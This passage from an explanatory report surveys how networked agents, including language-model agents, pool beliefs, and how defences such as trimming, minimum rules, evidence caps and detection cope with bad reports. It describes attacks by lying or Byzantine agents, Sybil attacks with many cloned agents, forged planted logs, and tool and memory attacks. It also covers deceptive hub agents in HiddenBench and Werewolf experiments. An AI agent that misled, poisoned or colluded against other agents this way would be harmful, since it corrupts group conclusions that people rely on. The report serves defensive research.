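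These teams resemble the ten agents in the table of archives that open different documents from one poisoned archive. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error unchanged. The study's models are fairly small (at most 72 billion parameters), so the exact percentages may not apply to frontier models.

In the previous section, pooling corrected almost every error when each of 100 agents had a separate 5 percent chance of being misled and misled agents trusted their sources no more than honest agents did. If all 100 agents run on one model and are either all misled or none are, pooling gives no protection, because the group has the same 5 percent chance of being wrong as a single agent.

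In most of these studies, every model was given the same question and the same information, so the measurements are most informative about errors that come from how a model interprets evidence. Agents with separate archives would also make errors that come from their documents, and those errors could be more independent.

### When agents share their way of reading evidence

So far, agents have not shared their likelihood models. But language-model agents usually explain their reasoning, and an explanation can change how another agent interprets its own documents. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides model this with two networks, one for beliefs and one for interpretations, and an agent can be influential in one but not the other. In each round, an agent takes a weighted geometric average of its neighbours' likelihood models, pools their beliefs log-linearly, and then interprets its new signal with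 the averaged likelihood model.

Because the agents never check their interpretations against data, the interpretations converge to the geometric average of everyone's initial interpretation, weighted by centrality in the interpretation network. The group then behaves like a single agent that uses this shared interpretation and sees a mixture of everyone's data, weighted by centrality in the belief network. All agents become certain of whichever state best fits that mixture.

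The community in the earlier vaccine example had demanding expectations. The full example adds a moderate community, also with 70 percent of people vaccinated. The table gives the share of severe cases that each expects to see among vaccinated people:

| Community | Expected share if the vaccine works | Expected share if it doesn't | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Demanding | 5% | 80% | 36% |

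The cut-off is the share at which the evidence for and against the vaccine balances. Suppose both communities see that 40 percent of severe cases are among the vaccinated, which means the vaccine prevents about 71 percent of severe disease. The average evidence per case is then +0.17 for the moderate community and −0.17 for the demanding one.

If they share only beliefs, the community with more influence in the belief network decides the outcome. If they also share interpretations, both communities apply the same reading to the same data, so the belief network no longer matters and the result depends on whose reading spreads:

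| | Moderate community's share of belief influence | Moderate community's share of interpretation influence | Average evidence, beliefs only | Average evidence, interpretations shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 10% | 90% | −0.14 | +0.16 |
| Corruption | 90% | 10% | +0.14 | −0.12 |

In the first case, the common cut-off is about 48 percent, so the observed 40 percent counts in the vaccine's favour and the demanding community learns the truth. In the second, the cut-off falls to about 37 percent, so the moderate community, which had read its data correctly, now takes the same data as proof that the vaccine fails. Sharing interpretations removed the bias in the first case and spread it to everyone in the second, even though none of the data were false.

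Sharing interpretations can lead a group to the wrong conclusion even if every member's initial interpretation is correct. Suppose the vaccine works in both communities but less well in the moderate one, where 50 percent of severe cases are among the vaccinated, compared with 5 percent in the demanding one. Each community correctly expects its own rate, so if they share only beliefs, both learn that the vaccine works. But suppose they also share interpretations, and the moderate community has 90 percent of the influence over beliefs while the demanding one has 90 percent of the influence over interpretations. Their common cut-off for rejecting the vaccine is then about 38 percent. The share of severe cases among the vaccinated, weighted by belief influence, is 45.5 percent, so both communities reject a vaccine that works.

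Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that when every agent starts with a correct reading of its own data, sharing interpretations as well as beliefs is never better than sharing beliefs alone, and can be worse only if the agents' data differ. Agents with specialised archives could face this problem, since a rule that suits laboratory logs may be wrong for newspaper reports. If some agents misread their data, sharing interpretations may help or harm.

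The model's strongest assumption is that evidence never changes an agent's interpretation of its signals. The demanding community expects a share of 5 or 80 percent and keeps seeing 40 percent without ever doubting its expectations. Agents that checked their interpretations against the data might notice the mismatch, and Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that such agents could correct some misinterpretations.

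### An aggregator that learns from the beliefs it influences

Agents can also come to share an error because they all consult the same AI system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to DeGroot's model, where no evidence arrives after the start. In every round, the aggregator and the agents update as follows:

new output = λ × old output + (1 − λ) × weighted average of current estimates

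agent's new estimate = (1 − β) × average of neighbours' estimates + β × aggregator's output.

The weights in the first line represent how much each group contributes to the training data. The aggregator keeps a share λ of its old output, so a low λ means fast updating. β is how much an agent relies on the aggregator. Everyone ends up with the same estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues define the *learning gap* as the distance between this estimate and the plain average of all the initial signals.

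The population is then divided into a majority and a minority, and members of each mostly hear their own group. Suppose the majority is two-thirds of the population, and any two people are ten times as likely to hear each other if they belong to the same group. Without an aggregator, the majority's signals get 78 percent of the weight in the final estimate instead of the 67 percent that its size would justify.

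Adding a seemingly fair aggregator, one that gives the majority exactly two-thirds of its training weight, can widen the gap when the minority relies on it heavily (β = 0.5) and the majority hardly at all (β = 0.05). If the aggregator keeps almost none of its old output each round, the majority's share rises to 83 percent, because the minority now hears much more of the majority's opinion while the majority still mostly hears itself. If the aggregator keeps 99 percent, the majority's share falls to 68 percent, close to the ideal.

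Acemoglu and colleagues study which training weights reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation within a given range and for every pattern of reliance on the aggregator. They prove that almost no weights do this (the set has measure zero) when λ is below a threshold, but that a whole range of weights does when λ is above it.

They attribute the result to feedback, since a fast aggregator trains on opinions that the network and its own earlier output have already distorted. The slow aggregator also benefits in this model because its first output averages the original signals, before anyone has exchanged opinions, and a high λ preserves that average for a long time. If it started from distorted opinions, it would preserve the distortion instead.

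When both groups rely equally on the aggregator, giving a two-thirds majority more than 80 percent of the weight in the aggregator's training data always makes learning worse. Favouring the minority can correct the imbalance, but only when reliance is low and segregation is intermediate.

The result also depends on evidence arriving only once. If agents pooled log-odds and kept receiving signals that they read correctly, the aggregator, like the press agent without evidence, could slow their learning but not prevent it. Repeated exchange without new evidence is riskier. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) shows that two agents that mistake each other's answers for fresh data become certain of a value that almost surely differs from the best estimate.

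Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones. They assume two topics and two groups, and each group has evidence only about its own topic. Each topic has a local aggregator that trains only on the informed group's estimates, and the informed group relies on that aggregator more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators bring estimates on both topics closer to the truth than having no aggregator would. Replacing them with a single global aggregator, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes estimates on at least one topic worse, because giving more weight to the group informed about one topic means giving less to the group informed about the other.

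Part of the local aggregators' advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. Uninformed agents start with an estimate of zero, and the global aggregator averages those zeros in as if they were evidence. An aggregator that could recognise uninformed agents would avoid some of this loss. For the reservoir agents, the equivalent of local aggregators would be two summaries, one using only the laboratory evidence and the other only the hospital evidence.

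## Pooling rules designed to withstand bad reports

Linear and log-linear pooling use every report an agent receives, so a few confident agents with bad evidence can outweigh everyone else. Other rules discard, limit or check some of the reports. Much of the research on these rules assumes the worst possible opponent, which computer scientists call a *Byzantine* agent. It knows the true state, the network and everyone's messages, coordinates with others like it, and can send different reports to different neighbours. A rule that works whatever such agents send also works when honest agents are misled, provided the total number of Byzantine and misled agents is within the rule's limit.

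### Discarding the extremes

Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, assume that at most f agents are bad. The honest agents know f but not which agents are bad. In each round, and for each pair of states, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the log-odds that its neighbours report.
2. It discards the f highest and the f lowest.
3. It averages the rest with its own log-odds, giving each the same weight.
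4. It adds the evidence from all the signals it has received so far.

Suppose f is 2 and an agent with log-odds of 0.5 receives −9.2, −4.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 from its neighbors. A plain average of all eight numbers is −1.25, a belief of 0.22. The trimming rule keeps only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 from the neighbors and averages them with the agent's own 0.5 to get 0.45, a belief of 0.61, before the agent adds its own evidence. The rule also discards 0.9 and 1.1, which may well have been honest.

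A bad report survives the trimming only if it lies between two honest ones. If no honest report were at least as high, the f reports discarded at the top would also be bad, making f + 1 bad agents, more than the assumed maximum of f. The same argument applies at the bottom. The trimmed average therefore equals some weighted average of honest log-odds, with weights that the bad agents can shift from round to round but can't make negative. As with fixed centralities, no such weights can make the evidence of agents that read their signals correctly count against the truth.

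All the weight can still fall on agents with no evidence. Suppose ten agents all hear one another, start at a belief of 0.5 and assume f = 1, and only the laboratory agent has informative documents. Its report differs from all the others in every round, so the other nine always discard it and stay at 0.5. Su and Vaidya therefore need a stronger condition than strong connection. To check it, one removes the bad agents from the network and then deletes up to f further incoming links from each remaining agent, in every possible combination. Each resulting network must contain exactly one *source component*, a strongly connected group that hears nobody outside it. The members of that group must be able to identify the truth from their combined signals, because everyone else may depend on them.

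If every agent hears every other agent, the first part of the condition holds when the network has at least 3f + 1 agents. A source component then contains at least n − 2f of the n agents, so at least 2f + 1 agents must be informed about each pair of states to guarantee that the component includes one of them. A network of 100 can therefore tolerate 33 bad agents if 67 agents are informed about each pair, whereas log-linear pooling could tolerate only four misled agents in the earlier 4.4 percent example. In a star network, where the other agents hear only a coordinator, deleting one link cuts an agent off, so the guarantee fails even for f = 1.

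Su and Vaidya argue that no rule based on reaching consensus can work under a weaker condition than this. Their first rule, which trims whole sets of beliefs instead of one pair of states at a time, needs a stronger one because it has to tolerate the loss of m × f links per agent, where m is the number of states. It is also very slow to compute. Ntemos and colleagues consider the network requirements strict even in later work that relaxes them, since an agent needs more neighbours than there are bad agents to avoid being isolated.

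The fourth step of the rule adds the evidence from every past signal again each round, so after t rounds the first document counts t times and the latest counts once. Each document's weight grows by one per round instead of doubling, so an unlucky first document doesn't decide the outcome as it did in the over-counting example. But the log-odds grow with the square of time, so the beliefs soon stop being usable as probabilities. With ten honest agents and 60 percent sources, the average log-odds after 100 rounds would be about 410, while all 1,000 documents together justify about 81.

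### Letting the lowest belief decide

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) replace averaging with a minimum rule in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*. Each agent keeps local beliefs, which come only from its own signals, and actual beliefs, which it sends to its neighbours. To update its actual beliefs, the agent takes, for each state, the minimum of its local belief, its previous actual belief and its neighbours' actual beliefs, then rescales the results to sum to one.

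One agent that can rule out a false state is then enough to rule it out for everyone, at that agent's own speed. On the ring of seven agents described earlier, reaching odds of 100 to 1 against the false state that takes longest to exclude now takes about 35 rounds instead of about 250, because the six agents without relevant evidence no longer dilute the evidence of the one that has it. An honest agent that receives a run of misleading signals does no lasting harm. Mitra and colleagues prove that, when all agents read their signals correctly, their beliefs in the true state almost surely never fall to zero.

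A misled agent is far more dangerous here than under averaging, because its low belief in the truth spreads in the same way. Suppose one agent among 100 has the 90 percent error from the earlier example, and the other 99 have 60 percent sources. If everyone hears everyone and each signal carries exactly its average evidence, the honest agents' belief in the true state falls to about 0.02 after four rounds. Under log-linear pooling, it would take five such misled agents to produce a wrong result. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't in general handle a network in which no single state fits everyone's signals.

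To fix this, their second rule has each agent with at least 2f + 1 neighbours discard the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' beliefs about each state. The agent then takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own local belief. An agent with fewer neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own signals. Here f is the maximum number of bad agents among any honest agent's neighbours, so a large network can contain many more than f in total.

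The proof requires that, for each pair of states, any group of agents who can't tell the two apart includes at least one member with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside the group. So unless every agent can tell the two states apart, at least 2f + 1 agents must be able to, as in the fully connected case above. A computer can check this condition quickly, but it isn't obvious whether the same is true of Su and Vaidya's condition. However, the guaranteed rate of learning falls from that of the best-informed agent to that of the least informed honest agent who can distinguish the states.

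In a simulation with nine agents and three states, one agent reported a belief of 0.1 in the true state from round 20 on, whatever it observed. Linear and log-linear pooling never recovered, while the trimmed minimum led the honest agents to the truth. The simulation tested only one simple attack by a single adversary on one network, so the theorem is better evidence of how the rule copes with cleverer adversaries.

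### Counting agents with little data for less

Trimming protects honest agents from bad neighbours but assumes that the honest agents' own likelihood models are exact. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that have had to estimate their models from a limited number of past examples.

Suppose the laboratory agent knows what logs look like when no spill has reached the reservoir only from R old logs, of which r reported contamination. It compares two explanations of the new logs: that they come from the same source as the old ones, and that nothing is known about their source. For signals with two possible values, the ratio between these explanations settles, after an unlimited number of new logs, at

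(R + 1) × C(R, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(R − r),

where p is the true share of new logs that report contamination and C(R, r) is the number of ways to choose r logs out of R. A ratio well above 1 supports the state, one well below 1 counts against it, and one near 1 leaves the question open.

The spill did reach the reservoir, so p is 0.8. If 40 percent of the old logs reported contamination, the ratio for "did not reach" depends heavily on how many there were:

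| Old logs | Ratio for "did not reach" | Pooled ratio if nine other agents have no old logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 0.18 |

The agents pool these ratios by geometric average, so an agent with no old logs contributes a 1 and moves nobody towards either state. The ratios stay finite however many new logs arrive, because an agent can't learn from new logs what the old state looked like. Agents become certain, as in the familiar result, only when the supply of old logs is unlimited.

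This helps when agents are misled because they have too little data. Suppose that, by chance, four of the five old logs had reported contamination. An ordinary agent would conclude that 80 percent of logs normally report contamination without a spill, and would treat the new logs as a perfect fit for the false state. Under the rule of Hare and colleagues, the ratio for that state is 2.5, which is mild support. They also evaluate each state separately instead of rescaling the ratios to sum to one, because rescaling can favour a false state just because it has more old examples.

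The rule does not help with an agent that has a lot of bad data. If a forger plants 500 old logs, supposedly from past spills, and only 40 percent of them show contamination, the agent's ratio for the true state is about e^(−188). In the pooled average, that outweighs about 95 honest agents with 50 genuine logs each, because disagreement with old examples lowers the ratio much faster than agreement raises it.

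The proof also doesn't cover lies, because it assumes that neighbours report truthfully. Hare and co-authors analyse malicious agents in a separate paper from the same year. Ntemos and colleagues describe two grades of attacker in their account of earlier work on attacks through likelihood models. A weak attacker falsifies only its likelihood model, as in the attacks described earlier, while a strong one also filters out what honest agents tell it. A strong attacker that filters out everything they tell it acts like the earlier stubborn agent whose conviction kept growing.

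### Limiting what one signal can do

A cruder defence is to cap how far any one signal may move an agent's log-odds. The following is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose the cap is ln 1.5 = 0.405, which is the step that an honest agent with a 60 percent source takes anyway. Honest agents then lose nothing, while a misled agent can lose at most 0.405 per round even if its source is always wrong. With equal centralities and log-linear pooling, the share f of misled agents needed to defeat the network in that worst case solves

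(1 − f) × 0.081 = f × 0.405,

which gives one in six.

| Misled agents' sources | Share needed without a cap | Share needed with a cap of ln 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| trusted as 90% accurate, wrong 90% of the time | 4.4% | 20% |
| trusted as 99% accurate, wrong 90% of the time | 2.2% | 20% |
| trusted as 99% accurate, always wrong | 1.7% | 17% |

The cap keeps the share from dropping below one in six. Without it, raising the misled agents' trust in their sources can make the share arbitrarily small. The simulated attacks by Ntemos and colleagues already had a loose cap of 5.29. If the cap had matched the honest agents' step of 1.39 at 80 percent accuracy, the attackers would have needed half the centrality instead of 21 percent.

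The cap slows learning for honest agents with strong evidence. An agent whose source really is 99 percent accurate could go from a belief of 0.5 to 0.99 after one document. Under the cap it needs twelve, and its average evidence per document falls from 4.50 to 0.40. If no other agent in the network has informative evidence, everyone learns eleven times more slowly.

A cap can even turn an honest agent into a misled one. Suppose one document in five is a damning internal memo if the spill reached the reservoir, and one in a hundred if it did not. A memo adds 3.00 to the log-odds and any other document subtracts 0.21, for an average of +0.43. The cap cuts the memo to 0.405 but leaves the small subtractions alone, and the average becomes

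0.2 × 0.405 − 0.8 × 0.213 = −0.09.

The agent now drifts towards the false state even though its documents are genuine and its likelihood model is correct. A designer can avoid this by scaling down all of an agent's evidence by the same factor, so that its largest possible step equals the cap. The agent with the memos then contributes less than it could, but the average stays positive, at 0.06, and the limit of one in six still holds if the other honest agents have 60 percent sources.

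### Finding the bad agents from their reports

Instead of limiting everyone, an outside observer could try to work out whose evidence points the wrong way. An agent's belief alone won't show this, because pooling pulls a misled agent towards its neighbours. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024), in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, recover the evidence from the way beliefs change over time. Their agents pool log-linearly but give new signals a fixed weight δ and older information a weight of 1 − δ:

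new log-odds = (1 − δ) × weighted average of previous log-odds + δ × new evidence.

The observer sees everyone's log-odds in every round but doesn't know the network weights. It first estimates the weights from how fluctuations in one agent's log-odds affect another's a round later. It then subtracts the inherited part of each report to recover the new evidence. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the weighted average of an agent's own and its neighbours' previous log-odds is 2.0, the inherited part is 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80. If the agent then reports 1.66, the evidence from its latest signal was (1.66 − 1.80)/0.1 = −1.4. A single signal like this could be chance, so the observer averages the agent's evidence over many rounds. The sign of that average shows which of two states the agent's signals favour.

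The method therefore recovers only the average log-likelihood ratios, not the full likelihood models. It requires the value of δ and the complete record of beliefs, and it assumes that the agents follow the pooling rule and that no signal is infinitely strong evidence. The error bound shrinks as more rounds are averaged, and is larger for agents whose signals barely distinguish the states.

Shumovskaia and colleagues tested the method on photographs of toy buses and cars. Each agent had a small neural network that received only part of the picture. The central agent saw a car while the others saw a bus. The network's average accuracy was 0.80, and the method identified which object each agent had seen with an average accuracy of 0.99.

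The result is less general than that figure suggests, because the test used only the 72 of 100 splits in which every agent's classifier was right at least half the time. A classifier that is usually wrong resembles an honest but misled agent, so the test mostly left out the hardest case to interpret. In principle the method would flag such an agent too, but it can't distinguish a broken classifier from a malicious one. It also can't determine which state is true, so if most agents are misled, the few with good evidence stand out.

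### When the bad agents are not few

All of these defences assume that bad agents are limited in number, influence or the kind of mistake they make. That assumption can fail in AI systems, where one operator can often start many agents cheaply and many agents often run on the same base model.

Su and Vaidya suggest that agents could learn the limit f from long-run performance statistics. That is reasonable for sensors that occasionally fail, but not for software that an attacker can copy in what security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. If 100 honest agents assume f = 10, the guarantee no longer holds once an attacker adds 11 malicious ones. If the attacker adds 50, it fails for any choice of f, even if every agent hears every other agent.

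Trimming can make the outcome worse when agents share a base model. Suppose eight of ten agents misread their documents in the same way, the other two read theirs correctly, and f is 2. The two correct agents report the highest log-odds for the truth, so each of the eight discards those two reports. Plain log-linear pooling would have counted them, and might have reached the truth if their evidence was strong enough.

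| Defence | Misled agents | Lying agents | One operator runs many agents | All agents share a faulty base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming (Su and Vaidya) | covered, up to f in total | covered, up to f in total | the number of bad agents exceeds f | no honest evidence left to average |
| Trimmed minimum (Mitra and colleagues) | covered, up to f per neighbourhood | covered, up to f per neighbourhood | bad agents fill a neighbourhood | local beliefs are wrong too |
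| Uncertain models (Hare and colleagues) | only those short of data | not covered | false reports dominate the average | helps only if the fault comes from too little data |
| Cap on evidence | raises the share needed | not covered, since a liar can ignore it | no protection | slows the drift to the false state |
| Detection (Shumovskaia and colleagues) | covered, if someone knows which state is true | only if they follow the pooling rule | honest agents can look like the exception | nobody stands out |

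None of the rules in the table can detect whether two matching reports come from separate evidence, because a belief does not include a record of the documents it is based on.

### Keeping a record of each update

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that language-model agents store each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, a score for how open it is to manipulation, the evidence for it and the reliability of the source. A filter called a Cognitive Firewall would block large belief changes that have little evidence behind them. A second check would give the group's opinion less weight if the sources seem to depend on one another, the evidence is thin, the agents appear to coordinate, or the agreement comes from a single cluster.

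The second check, a record of sources, is meant to close a gap that the other defences leave. If ten agents cite the same forged log, an eleventh could use the record to count that log only once. The record would not reveal that ten agents sharing a base model had misread ten separate genuine logs in the same way, because it would show ten independent sources. A lying agent could also invent its records, so someone would have to check them against the original documents.

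The tests so far mostly concern the first filter. Li and colleagues simulated two kinds of manipulation, one of them in the party game Werewolf, and found that the safeguards reduced both, but they had to assume how manipulation changes beliefs. They also built a prototype, which reduced the share of unsafe outcomes from 67.9 to 8.2 percent on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text. The filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless cases. On 400 attacks through tools and memory, the share in which the agent chose the attacker's tool fell from 6.5 percent to zero. These results are useful for protecting a single agent, but the paper reports no test of the check on group agreement or of agents pooling probabilities over a network.

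## Experiments on whether language-model agents pool beliefs as the theory assumes

The pooling rules described so far are formulas that a designer writes into each agent. A language-model agent usually has no such formula and instead generates a new opinion from a prompt containing its neighbours' opinions, so only an experiment can show whether the new opinion resembles a weighted average. The experiments so far seem to contradict one another. Agents that exchanged probabilities followed the log-linear rule closely, while agents that argued in prose reached a consensus that was only weakly related to their initial opinions.

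### Agents that exchange probabilities

Firsova and colleagues ran the most direct test. Copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to identify a film from tags such as "crime" or "romance". In the first experiment, 12 agents split 691 tags and chose between *Pulp Fiction*, *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*. In the second, 23 agents had about 2,000 tags, and *Fight Club* replaced *Jurassic Park*. *Pulp Fiction* was the right answer both times.

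Every agent started by assigning equal probability to each of the three films, and received two prompts per round. The first contained the agent's previous belief and a new tag, which the agent had to use to update its probabilities. The second contained the updated beliefs of the agent and its neighbours, and the agent had to revise its own belief again. Each experiment lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 10 times.

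To calculate the theory's predictions, the experimenters needed the language model's likelihoods, meaning how probable it considers each tag under each film. They obtained these by showing the model a single tag in a fresh conversation, telling it to treat the films as equally likely beforehand, and asking how probable each film now was. With equal priors, Bayes' rule makes these answers proportional to the likelihoods, and the unknown constant cancels when beliefs are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the model answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some tag, an agent with beliefs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 should move to 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 after seeing that tag.

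The researchers pooled these calculated beliefs log-linearly, with equal weights, and compared the result with what the agents reported. They measured the difference by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the theory predicts 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 and an agent reports 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the distance is 0.05. The reported beliefs stayed close to the predictions, and the distance did not grow over the 15 rounds. Firsova and colleagues plot the distances but don't give an overall average. In both networks, the beliefs concentrated on *Pulp Fiction*.

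The prediction relied on the model's own reading of the tags, so the close match shows how the agents combined evidence but doesn't test whether they read it correctly. If gpt-oss-120b had consistently misread the tags, the theory could have predicted the model's progress towards the wrong film just as well.

The match also can't show which average the agents used, because the researchers tested only the log-linear rule. When two agents hold beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1, the linear and log-linear pools are only 0.06 apart. Near certainty, the distance can also be small when the log-odds differ greatly. Beliefs of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, but the second has twice the log-odds, and the theory's learning rate is measured in log-odds.

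The protocol also built in much of what the theory assumes. It gave the agents their neighbours' latest beliefs as numbers, kept the reading of evidence separate from pooling, and did not let agents argue with one another. In the second experiment, the researchers made the task harder by splitting some tags into single words and occasionally giving an agent a tag from the wrong film. These changes resemble noise from an honest source. The researchers did not include an agent whose tags persistently favoured the wrong film, so the experiment did not test the threshold for misled agents.

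### Agents that argue in prose

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents write to each other instead. In each experiment, 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, euthanasia or remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started out for the topic, against it or neutral. Its prompt specified how much weight to give its own opinion, either 60 or 80 percent, with the rest divided equally among its neighbours. Another language model, gpt-5-nano, scored every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

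The agents usually came to agree. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of their opinions started at about 0.4 and fell exponentially to about 0.1. The speed also matched the theory. If agents repeatedly average their opinions, the number of rounds needed to halve their disagreement is

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of network weights. It is the same eigenvalue that determines the spectral gap, so the earlier ring of ten agents, with a gap of 0.049, would halve its disagreement about every 14 rounds. Across 110 experiments with different networks and self-weights, the measured halving times closely followed this formula.

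The opinion the agents agreed on did not match the one averaging predicts, which is the centrality-weighted average of their initial opinions. The root mean squared error of that prediction was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the predictions were sorted into for, neutral and against, they were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. With only for and against, they were right 60 percent of the time.

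An error of 0.32 is large compared with how much the predictions vary. If the agents are equally central, the predicted consensus is the average of 20 opinions drawn evenly from three positions, which has a standard deviation of only 0.09 around the neutral value of 0.5. The groups must therefore often have ended up well away from neutral.

In further experiments with lopsided starting opinions, groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted the other way, towards favouring it. Yazici and colleagues attribute this to biases the model acquired in training, and mention seeing such biases in other models too.

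A follow-up with other models supports this explanation. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models post messages about contested topics. They tested which of three additions to simple averaging best explained how opinions changed: attachment to one's initial opinion, a preference for like-minded neighbours, or a constant pull towards an opinion specific to the model and topic. Including the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent, and the pattern was similar across model families, topics and networks. Probine and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which classical averaging models did fit small groups of agents.

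Such a pull can explain why the theory predicts the speed of agreement but not its content. Suppose every agent gives a small weight w to a fixed opinion b:

new opinion = (1 − w) × weighted average of current opinions + w × b.

Each round then multiplies the agents' disagreement by (1 − w)|λ₂| instead of |λ₂|. If w is 0.05 and |λ₂| is 0.8, the halving time falls from 3.1 to 2.5 rounds, which would be hard to notice in an experiment. But the initial opinions' share of the result shrinks to (1 − w)^t after t rounds, which is under 2 percent after 80 rounds. By then almost everything the agents agree on comes from b, which acts like a hidden stubborn agent that influences all of them.

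These discussions had no fresh evidence and no true answer, so they test how agents pool opinions, not whether they learn. A pull of this kind could still matter a great deal when there is a truth to find, because a bias that returns in every round can prevent learning, while a bad prior only delays it. In the earlier example of a stubborn agent with fixed log-odds s, the other agents' log-odds settled around s + a/w, where a is their average evidence. If the agents have 60 percent sources, so a is 0.081, and a 5 percent pull (w = 0.05) towards a belief of 0.1 in the true state, their log-odds settle around −0.58, a belief of 0.36, however long they keep reading honest documents.

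Expressing beliefs in prose may introduce errors. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers store each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One model turns the number into a statement, and another turns the statement back into numerical evidence for the listeners. In every model tested, what listeners received was systematically distorted from what speakers believed. Some of the mismatch that Yazici and colleagues found could therefore come from how they scored the messages, though scoring errors alone would hardly explain why groups changed sides.

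### Whom an agent can see and whom it heeds

In the classical models, an agent gives a fixed weight to each neighbour it hears. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic for language models, which have limited context and may respond to only part of it. The paper distinguishes *exposure*, the messages an agent could see, from *realized influence*, the weight each source actually receives. (Liu, Zhang and colleagues are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied conservative and radical agents.)

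They calculate realized influence from a score for each source, which multiplies the agent's exposure to the source by the source's own centrality. The *attention width* β then determines how sharply influence concentrates on the highest scores:

influence of source j = (score of j)^(1/β) / sum over all sources k of (score of k)^(1/β).

For an agent with three sources whose scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives:

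| Attention width β | Source A | Source B | Source C | Messages the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | A |
| 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | A and B |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | all three |
| 10 | 35% | 33% | 32% | all three |

The last column follows from how the experiments work. The software ranks the sources by influence, includes messages until their sources account for 90 percent of the total, and withholds the rest. Attention width is therefore a software setting. The experiments show what happens when agents receive fewer messages, but the researchers did not measure how many messages language models ignore by themselves.

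Liu and colleagues measure the consequences by an *effective sample size*. If qᵢ is the share of agent i's initial estimate in the group's final estimate, then

effective sample size = 1 / (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²).

This number equals n when all agents have equal influence. Here it falls because a few agents hold most of the influence, even though the agents' errors are independent. The effective number of independent agents discussed earlier was low because the agents' errors were correlated.

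With very narrow attention, the effective sample size can shrink to 2 however large the group is. This happens when every agent's highest-scoring source is the same central agent, or hub, and the hub's own highest-scoring source is one other agent. In the limit, those two share all the influence equally. With very wide attention and mutual links, the effective sample size is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)² / (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²),

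where dᵢ is the number of agents that agent i hears, including itself. It equals n only if everyone hears equally many. In the earlier star network around one coordinator, it never exceeds 9. Wide attention thus doesn't remove the problem that Golub and Jackson identified, in which one agent keeps a fixed share of influence as the group grows.

The researchers first tested this on a task in which 12 agents estimate a number from noisy private signals. They placed a leader with a wrong estimate at the centre. With Qwen2.5-3B, the group's average error was 41.5 when β was 0.1 and 5.4 when β was 10. When they removed centrality from the scores, the error was only 5.5 even with narrow attention, because agents no longer favoured the leader.

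In a related set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the influence-weighted average explained 74 percent of the variation in the groups' final estimates, compared with 28 percent for a plain average of the initial estimates. That is good evidence that the weights matter. The gap between the agents' estimates and the theoretical ones also stayed below a calculated ceiling in all 254 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ceiling uses the largest error measured in the same run, and simple algebra guarantees that the gap can't exceed it.

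### Collapse and recovery on three benchmarks

The same software controlled attention on three benchmarks that other researchers had developed. One of them, HiddenBench, splits the clues to a problem among agents so that none can solve it alone. In one task, a field team must choose a refuge after a chemical spill. Everyone knows that Maple Lodge is the official safe site. One agent also knows that the chemical cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, another that the road to Maple Lodge has been washed out, and a third that Cedar Station has a working radio. A fourth agent, with no clue of its own, chose Maple Lodge when it received only the first agent's message, but chose Cedar Station, the right answer, when it received all three.

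In the main runs, the researchers made the hub stubborn. It always recommended a fixed wrong option and read nobody else's messages. In a second benchmark, the party game Werewolf, innocent players must pool their alibis to identify the werewolf, which sat at the hub and made a false accusation. The table shows how often the groups were right:

| | HiddenBench, 8 agents: β = 0.1 | HiddenBench: β = 10 | Werewolf, 6 agents: β = 0.1 | Werewolf: β = 10 |
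|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading hub | 8% | 73% | 0% | 87% |
| Misleading hub, equalised influence | 67% | 60% | 55% | 48% |
| Hub not misleading | 58% | 72% | 71% | 91% |

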